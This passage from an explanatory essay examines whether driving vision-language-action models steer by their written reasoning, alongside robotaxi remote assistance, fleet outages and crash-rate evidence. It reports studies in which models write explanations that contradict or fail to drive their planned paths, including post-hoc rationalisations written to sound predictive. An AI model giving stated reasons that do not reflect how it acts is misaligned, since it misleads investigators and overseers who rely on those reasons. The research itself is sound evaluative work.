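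This result seriously weakens the case for treating a high planning score as evidence of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about whether reasoning can help. Over three seconds, a car's recent movement largely determines where it will go next, and the other vehicles in this closed-loop test do not react to it. If a model scores as well without images as with them, reasoning about the images can make almost no difference to the score. Song and colleagues attribute part of the good performance to weak tests. A scene in which an officer waves the car through a red light would be a better test, because predicting from the car's past motion would give the wrong action.

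Their other experiments are more informative because they made the model's sources of information conflict. In one, the researchers mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a drift to the left read as a drift to the right. The model still wrote a correct argument for going left, based on the images, and then planned a path to the right. The researchers found this contradiction in every output they inspected. In another, they falsely reported that the car was sliding sideways at a tenth of its speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the slide would have carried the car.

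They also replaced the stated decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene. The model's open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

The way DriveMind's explanations were written may have contributed to this. GPT-4.1 wrote them after seeing the path the driver took, under instructions to sound as if it were predicting. The explanations were therefore rationalisations, although human reviewers rejected only two of the 5,000 they checked. A model that imitates them learns to write reasons that fit a path, which is different from using reasons to choose a path. NVIDIA's labelling procedure avoids some of this problem by restricting annotators to causes visible before the driver acted.

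### Changing the words and nothing else

Most of the DriveMind comparisons are between separately trained models, each of which may have learned to do without whatever was missing. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested models without changing them. They let each model write its explanation, edited it, and had the model compute a path from the edited explanation and the original images.

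One explanation read "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." In the edited version given to the model, the truck was blocking the left and the instruction was to nudge right. If the words determine the steering, the path should move to the right.

Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also gave the model a paraphrase of its own explanation and subtracted the effect:

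*Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)*.

Here *D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths, one computed from the altered text and one from the original. If an edit moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning would be 0.6 metres.

To compare models, the researchers divided this effect by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5 that distance was 3.28 metres, so an effect of 0.6 metres would be about 18%. The table gives these percentages, calculated from the published distances. AutoVLA appears twice because the researchers ran it on two datasets.

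| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with full stops | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM data) | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA (NVIDIA data) | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Orion | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

For AutoVLA and Orion, deleting or blanking the text had an average effect of 15.65%, compared with 3.26% for changing its meaning. Telling Orion to do the opposite of the text it had generated moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. These models evidently depend on having some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters much less. An empty explanation is also unlike anything in their training, which alone could disrupt the path.

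Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its written explanation had no more effect than rewording it, but changing the meaning had effects of 14% to 19%. Rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and its end point by about 2.1 metres. The model can therefore plan without an explanation, but a false one can shift the path it plans.

The type of training may explain this. Manalu and colleagues say that the Alpamayo R1 they tested differs from Alpamayo 1.5 only in lacking reinforcement learning. It responded strongly to just one of the three changes of meaning. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning rewards agreement between the text and the path. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but they rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct output format, and their model's planning did not improve. If this comparison holds up, developers can make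 the stated reasons affect the steering more, but only by rewarding that link specifically.

A small effect isn't necessarily a fault. In the truck example, the images still showed the truck on the right, so a car that followed the edited sentence would have steered towards it. The experiment measures how much the path depends on the words, and a safe driver that checks the words against the images should sometimes give false ones very little weight. Blanking the cameras is also a demanding comparison, since it removes everything the car can see.

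### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also took unedited explanations that said the car would go left or right, and checked whether the path ended on the stated side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss, and Alpamayo R1's did in 59 of 121.

So AutoVLA's words agreed with its path far more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did, even though their meaning had less influence on the path. A common cause would produce this pattern. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could lead to both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left.

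Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from how the researchers measured direction. If a car moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend, its path still ends on the right. Alpamayo's explanations often describe such small nudges, whereas AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests real turns. Even so, Alpamayo's stated direction did not predict where the car would end up.

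In another experiment, the researchers used image editing to erase the object named in the explanation. The new explanations never treated the erased object as present, so the text responded to the images, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original explanation described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. After the researchers erased the truck, the new explanation described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

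*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether the car's words agree with its path while it is driving. This is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of positions. Such a check could catch contradictions like Alpamayo's. However, AutoVLA would usually pass when it states a direction, so passing would not show that the explanation had produced the path.

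### Asking models about causes

Another approach is to ask a model directly which things in a scene matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts visible objects by their effect on the car. In one example, the car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right.

- The green light is **active**. Removing it during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
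- The pedestrian is **dormant**. They are not affecting the car now, but could do so with a single realistic move in the next half second, such as stepping into the road.
- The parked car is a **distractor**. It is easy to see but has no plausible way of affecting what the car is doing.

These categories come close to what causal understanding requires, because a model that names whatever stands out will get the distractors wrong. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about real scenes from nuScenes. Some ask what would change if the light turned red, and others ask whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a map of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the maps. A later check of 365 questions found three wrong answers.

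Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The most accurate was the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason2, which answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score 45.8%, and four of the 13 models scored below that, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%.

A model could score at chance by guessing, so a score below chance suggests a problem beyond missing knowledge. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and some models tended towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Alpamayo 1.5 is built on a Cosmos-Reason model, so its training for driving seems to have damaged its ability to answer such questions. It may still have the information it uses to steer.

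The benchmark also has 1,000 counterfactual trajectories, or reference paths for a changed version of the scene. An AI agent plotted them point by point, subject to automatic checks for collisions, lane position and feasible motion. In the test, a model is given text saying, for example, that the light was red, and has to plan accordingly, but the images still show the original scene. Orion produced practically the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, with a suitable change in 48.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for Alpamayo 1.5. A planner that gives more weight to camera images than to text would do badly on this test, even though that weighting is often right on the road.

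Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with error in ordinary path planning (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The comparison is also between models, so it cannot show whether any one model's path follows from its own answers.

### Why two studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

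Chembu and colleagues also ran an editing experiment but reached a different conclusion from Manalu and colleagues. They took a scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with five alternatives: caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. None of them visibly changed the model's path. The researchers concluded that the model's action component never reads the reasoning.

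That conclusion rests on one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events and ran each test three times. Their average effect of 0.64 metres could come from large shifts in some scenes and none in many others, so it is compatible with an unchanged path in a single scene. Chembu and colleagues also judged the effect by comparing plotted paths, which could hide a small shift.

The inputs also differed: the single scene came from nuScenes, while Manalu and colleagues used data in the format for which NVIDIA designed Alpamayo. They also tested their editing method by feeding each model its own unchanged text. In the single-scene experiment, Alpamayo's path did not change with the text even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's motion, leaving the text as almost the only information. The reasoning may have no effect on the path in that scene, or the inserted text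 may not have reached the action component.

A third experiment helps to settle the matter. Alpamayo's action component refines each path in a series of steps. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, calculated every step both with and without the explanation and combined the results:

*v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)*.

Here *v₀* is the step without the explanation, *v₁* is the step with it, and *w* sets how much the explanation counts. At *w* = 0 the explanation has no influence, at *w* = 1 the model works as NVIDIA designed it, and higher values exaggerate the explanation's effect.

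In a closed-loop test of 300 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 passed 252 with its explanation and 243 without it. It had 13 at-fault collisions with the explanation and 21 without. But in an open-loop test, its path error was about 3% lower without the explanation. Removing the text changes the driving, so the action component must read it. It is less certain whether the text helps, partly because each scene had only one run per setting and a difference of nine passes could be chance.

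Giving the explanation half its normal weight reduced the open-loop error by 10% and led to 254 passes. A controller that Seo and Joa trained to adjust the weight at every step achieved 262. In one of their scenes, the explanation called for a lane change that was impossible on that road, and the unmodified model followed it and left the recorded path. The explanation influenced the steering there but made it worse, so following the stated reasons helps only when those reasons are good.

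Together, these experiments support Manalu and colleagues' finding that the text has a limited influence on Alpamayo 1.5, and are evidence against the claim that it has none.

### Causal grasp without words

A model may still have causal grasp even if its text does not affect its steering. A representation of the worker holding the stop sign could keep the car waiting even if the text never mentions the worker. In the probing study, Jeon and colleagues changed the plans of models that use no language at all. Reading a model's explanation therefore cannot replace tests that change the scene or the model's internal signals.

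Even if a car's text determines its steering, the car could still make the jacket mistake, because the text might read "wait for the worker" whenever a bright jacket appears.

People also give reasons after the fact. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road may later say she was thinking of the child who might follow, though her foot moved before she had thought of anything. Dreyfus's experienced driver, who slows for a bend without deliberating, would have to invent reasons if a passenger asked for them. People don't usually conclude from this that such drivers don't understand traffic, so it would be inconsistent to conclude it about a machine just because its commentary is unreliable.

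The commentary matters more for a machine, however, when developers present it as an explanation of what the car did. An investigator who relied on Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction would have been wrong in more than half of the scenes that Manalu and colleagues checked.

Foutter and colleagues tried to tie a model's driving more closely to its stated reasons. They trained a program to judge whether the model's description fits the images, its justification fits the description, its decision fits the justification, and its path fits both the decision and the justification. They then trained the model using those judgements as a reward. On artificially altered images of rare events, it was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading model without this training. This is some evidence that training for faithful reasons helps in unfamiliar scenes. But the researchers acknowledge that a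 model could pass all these checks and still compute its path in some other way, so the improvement may have come from closer use of the images rather than from steering by the stated reasons.

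## Stopping and asking a person

Robotaxi companies already use human judgement in unusual situations without building it into the car. When the software cannot decide what to do, the car slows or stops and sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who views the scene remotely and replies. Companies call this remote assistance and distinguish it from remote driving, in which someone elsewhere steers and brakes. The driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) cites a 2023 industry definition under which a remote assistant may give information or advice but may not drive.

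Aurora was answering US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how much their vehicles depend on such people. The replies are unusually detailed, though the companies had an interest in making the dependence look small.

### One request, from trigger to answer

Suppose a Waymo car stops behind the parked lorry and its software cannot determine whether the lorry is unloading or queuing. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car would send a request, and the system would match it with a free agent certified for that kind of question. The signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between the car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The agent then returns to a pool to wait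 for another car.

The car keeps control throughout, and Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. The car checks each suggestion against what its sensors show. In one published example, an agent proposed a path around an obstacle, and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

A remote agent cannot prevent a collision that is seconds away, so Waymo leaves emergency braking and swerving to the car. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 5 metres during a signal delay of 250 milliseconds, but 100 metres if the agent takes five seconds to look and decide. Thinking time therefore matters far more than the distance to the operations centre, although *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published on the replies, discusses signal delays at length.

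Companies give their helpers different powers. Those at Aurora, Zoox and May Mobility can only advise or approve. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla gives its operators the most power. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

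All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible for a suggested path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way. It is much less plausible for an answer about what something means, because the car requested help when its own software had not settled that question. A Waymo car in Austin drove on after the assistant in Michigan wrongly told it that it was not facing a school bus with active signals.

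### Detecting that a scene is new

A car that never asks gets no help, so the method depends on novelty detection, which means recognising that a scene differs from what the system can handle. Rarity makes this hard. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is truly novel, and a detector catches 99% of novel scenes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. A million scenes include 100 novel ones, of which it catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary scenes. The share of alarms that are right is

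*99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%*.

For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary scene in 10,000.

Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is 96 million ten-second scenes, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 960,000 needless requests for help. Each of the roughly 70 agents Waymo keeps on duty would receive one every 44 seconds. The agents might keep up, but they may stop looking closely if they see a hundred ordinary scenes for every strange one. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these requests but would also miss more of the scenes that matter.

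Missed scenes are the worse problem, because learned models can be confident when they are wrong. Many classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If an object scores 5 for "vehicle", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "pedestrian", the usual formula gives "vehicle" a probability of

*e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 97.6%*.

A fallen wardrobe could produce those scores, because the percentage only compares "vehicle" with the other two labels. It does not measure how closely the object resembles any vehicle in the training data.

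Engineers can measure that resemblance separately, by calculating how far the network's internal signals for a scene lie from those for the training scenes. This should work for a frozen road if all the training roads were dry or wet. It is less likely to flag the worker holding a stop sign, because pedestrians, poles and signs are all familiar. Engineers can also train several networks and have the vehicle ask a person for help when their outputs differ, but networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

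A car can ask for help without detecting that a situation is new, for example whenever it has stood still for 30 seconds without an obvious reason. A timer like this works when the car is stuck, but not when it keeps driving without detecting its mistake, as the Austin cars did when they passed school buses without stopping. A commentary in Streetsblog proposes that US regulators require evidence that a vehicle recognises situations outside its normal range and takes a safe default action.

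### Four conditions for help to work

Koopman thinks robotaxis are not viable today without remote assistants, except within very narrow limits, and gives four conditions for using them safely:

1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
2. The helper has to grasp the situation, including what led up to it.
3. The helper needs enough time and enough control to resolve it.
4. Helpers must rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the car often cannot correct them.

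The second condition requires more than a live camera view. The helper may need to know whether a person lying in front of the car tripped or was hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. Koopman also asks whether something might be under the tyres, which a helper would have needed to find out before the Cruise car pulled over. Working this out can take tens of seconds, while traffic keeps moving.

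Helpers can make mistakes. In Koopman's example, a car asks whether a traffic light is red. If the helper wrongly says it is green, the car can hardly be expected to work out the true colour before it enters the junction. Companies try to prevent such errors through training and checks. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. It measures both correctness and handling time, though improving one can worsen the other. Its letter does not include an error rate.

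Koopman overgeneralizes in saying that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. When a child runs out from between parked cars, the vehicle has no time to consult anyone, and calling a collision a failure to ask in time would not help an engineer prevent it.

He also claims that the industry has "already admitted defeat" on training cars to handle the heavy tail of rare situations. He argues that machines have no common sense and that companies have turned to people to supply it. The companies reply that these people only advise the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout, because Waymo's agents respond only when a car sends a request. The letter adds that cars request extra context even when they could confidently proceed.

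The two positions are partly about different things. A helper who never steers the vehicle can still make the decision that matters, as the one in Michigan did. But the fact that companies employ helpers shows only that they need them now or consider them worth the cost, not that better software could never replace them.

### What the staffing figures reveal

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Agents in the Philippines must hold a driving licence recognised there but don't need an American one. Markey criticised this and, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), asked the federal regulator to investigate the industry's practices. But the wrong answer about the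 school bus came from an agent in Michigan, so moving all the agents to the United States would not have prevented it.

These figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides in that time, so agents can spend at most about one minute and 45 seconds on the average ride. That is clearly too little for people to be driving the cars remotely, but if each answer took ten seconds, agents could still make ten decisions per ride.

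Nobody outside the companies can narrow this down, because all seven refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said the rate per mile had fallen significantly. May Mobility said the figures could mislead because companies count requests differently.

A falling rate of requests would be hard to interpret even if Waymo published it, because the cars might be handling more situations correctly or engineers might have raised the threshold for asking. The requests also range from checking whether a passenger has left the car to finding a way round an obstacle, and only some require judgement about a strange scene. Markey asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan, which would be more useful, but Waymo withheld that too.

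### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

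According to figures Waymo later gave regulators, reported in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, almost twice per car on average. In 96% of those cases the car eventually drove on, which leaves about 64 in which someone had to retrieve it. Waymo told KQED, in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that its own crews or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved cars twice. The city's records show that first responders moved cars at least four times.

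The number of dark signals alone does not explain the backlog. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., less than four hours after firefighters set out for the substation. If its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in about four hours, they averaged 29 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second confirmation, 15 agents could have kept up. Waymo has not published enough to show whether the backlog formed because requests came in bursts, because each took much longer than usual, or because only a few agents had the right certification.

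Some stalled robotaxis also blocked others, so freeing one might require moving another first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is badly suited to this. Suspending the service did not end the trouble at once, and reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call, mostly on hold, while stalled cars obstructed fire crews and an ambulance.

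Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who heads the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, used the outage to argue for regulating remote assistance. She pointed out in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California often loses power, so the outage was not an edge case.

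Staffing that works on ordinary days can fail in such an event because the requests are no longer independent. If a fleet of 3,000 cars sent an average of 20 unrelated requests a minute, the number in a given minute would rarely exceed 35. When one cause affects hundreds of cars together, the peak is hard to predict from the average.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and by changing its staffing plans for major incidents. Fewer requests for confirmation mean a shorter queue, but the confirmations may have been useful, because police were directing traffic at some junctions that day. A car that applied the four-way-stop rule there could have driven against an officer's signal.

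### Wuhan, March 2026

The second mass stoppage involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police in Wuhan said the first cars stopped at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 cars stopped. The city had over 1,000 Apollo Go cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so most of the fleet may have been unaffected.

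One passenger's car stopped just after a turn, and a message on its screen said staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an employee who blamed a network failure, and got out. People stopped on the ring roads could open the doors, but traffic was passing on both sides. Some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

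Police said only that the cause was a system malfunction. Experts cited by the Internet Info Agency (2026) thought a broken communication link was the most likely cause. A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and were designed to stop in place if that happened, but Baidu has not confirmed this. Baidu had not published a cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had restarted in some outer districts.

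China's government responded by halting new licences for driverless vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to control itself sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

Better judgement would have helped to different degrees in these cases. The Austin school bus case required a correct answer, which neither more helpers nor a faster link would have supplied. In San Francisco, the cars usually had the right rule, but too few people were available to confirm it. Greater confidence at dark junctions, whether from understanding or a firmer rule, would have shortened the queue. If a lost link stopped the cars in Wuhan, a better understanding of traffic would not have restored it, but stopping in better places would have reduced the danger.

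### Where and how long to stop

When a car can neither continue nor get an answer, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. Zoox gives an automated pull-over as an example, and Aurora says its trucks would leave the freeway if nobody responded. Stopping in the lane may also qualify, but its safety depends on the road.

Stopping does little harm on a quiet street at walking pace. On an expressway, even an attentive driver approaching a stationary car at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h) needs about 63 metres of clear view to react within 1.5 seconds and brake hard to a stop.

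The danger also grows the longer the car waits. If the chance of being hit is the same in each second, a car stopped in a lane for two hours faces roughly 720 times the risk of one that waits ten seconds for an answer. Stopping and asking can therefore be safe when helpers respond promptly but dangerous when they do not, so companies need to test the policy with no helpers available.

No single fallback suits every situation. The Cruise car with a pedestrian underneath it should have stayed put, but staying put was wrong in the middle lane of a ring road. A car on a railway crossing has to clear the track before stopping. Engineers can settle some of these choices in advance with a map of shoulders, exits and crossings, so the car does not need human-like understanding to make them. Others depend on what has just happened, so the car may need some understanding of cause and effect when it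 cannot reach a person.

### Whether a helper answers the argument

If a person tells a car what a scene means, the service can respond reliably even though the car's software lacks human-like understanding. So a car without that understanding doesn't have to fail in situations nobody foresaw. The companies with the most driving data still send certain questions to people, which lends some support to the premise that handling such situations requires understanding. But this is evidence about present software, and it doesn't show that only understanding could answer those questions.

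The answer is weakest where the car misreads a scene and sends no request. A defender of the argument can say that recognising one's own confusion is part of understanding, and Koopman describes human drivers in much this way, as sensing that something is off and slowing down to buy time. Yet a timer or a disagreement between two networks can also trigger a request. A company could measure how often such triggers miss a dangerous scene by having people review a random sample of drives in which the car made no request.

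A similar review could show how much human agents contribute when cars request help. Waymo logs every interaction, and its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. Its engineers could replay the remaining cases in simulation without the agent's answer and count how many end in a collision, an illegal manoeuvre or a car that never moves.

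## What the road record shows

Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles to test part of the argument. Nobody has established that their software understands traffic in either the causal or the human-like sense. If the cars still hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do, driving can become safer before anyone settles that question. The figures cover whole services, including the remote assistants, so they do not measure how safely the software would drive alone.

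### The insurers' count

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

The main difficulty was deciding which incidents to count. During those years, companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicate records, which left 977 incidents involving several companies, and then discarded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would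 have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted all of them.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

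The sorting was subjective, but it would take many errors to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. The researchers rejected 308 of its driverless crashes as too minor, and they would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of those, or 45%, for the two rates to be equal.

The advantage varied by city, from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes in about half a million miles.

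Other differences could favour Waymo. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo's cars drove in only parts of them. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say doing better than this average does not make a fleet "safe".

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes its own comparison with people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where it operates. The comparison now covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

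The table compares the two analyses, with rates per million miles. The intervals in the last three rows are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published totals with the human rate treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Injury crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |
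| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The count may be out of date because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

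These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The choice of area matters more in some cities. Waymo's injury benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's benchmark to about 4.56 and closes about 40% of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use. Even if the IIHS rate were the right benchmark, Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco would be about 64% below it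 after the same correction for unreported crashes, compared with 90% below Waymo's own benchmark.

Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The company also says that comparing its cars with unimpaired drivers would be useful, but that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles such people drive.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

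Nearly half of the difference in injury crashes comes from junctions. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles there, and Waymo's cars had 15. Waymo's advantage was much smaller in rear-end crashes, where its cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was usually the one in front.

An automated vehicle can avoid many junction crashes without understanding what a junction is for, because it watches cross traffic continuously and isn't impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. The crash rates are therefore strong evidence that automated vehicles respond reliably in common situations, where human drivers often fail through inattention. They are much weaker evidence of how the vehicles handle scenes that are hard to interpret.

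According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average human fleet, which includes old cars, mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Such braking could explain why Waymo's cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead. It explains less fully the 96% reduction at junctions, where avoiding a crash often depends on judging whether to enter at all.

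### Companies that publish no mileage

Outsiders can't calculate a comparable rate for Zoox or Tesla because American companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Hughes (2026) also criticizes the lack of public mileage data from Zoox and Tesla in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

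The IIHS study includes 53 Zoox crashes, ten of which a reasonable person might have reported. In one of those ten, the Zoox vehicle was probably the main contributor. None of the crashes counted as driverless operation, so they provide little evidence of how Zoox's vehicles drive without supervision. Tesla started its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period the study covers.

A crash count can't be judged without the number of miles driven, since ten crashes would be a good record over 50 million miles but a poor one over half a million. Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' vehicles are, because those companies use different sensors and software and operate in different areas.

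### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

A fleet can drive a long way without a fatal crash and still be more dangerous than people. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is

*e^(−λn)*.

This falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, the true rate is therefore below about *3/n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

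Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. They calculated that this would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

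Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but its record included a death. *Data*, a report on a Tucson news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after another car hit him. The death counts even if the Waymo vehicle did nothing wrong, because the human rate includes blameless drivers too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If nobody else died, Waymo would meet that requirement in about ten months at its pace in the second quarter of 2026.

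The threshold also depends on the human rate. Across the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, counting each driver in a crash separately. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 such crashes in the study's 50 million miles. They had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

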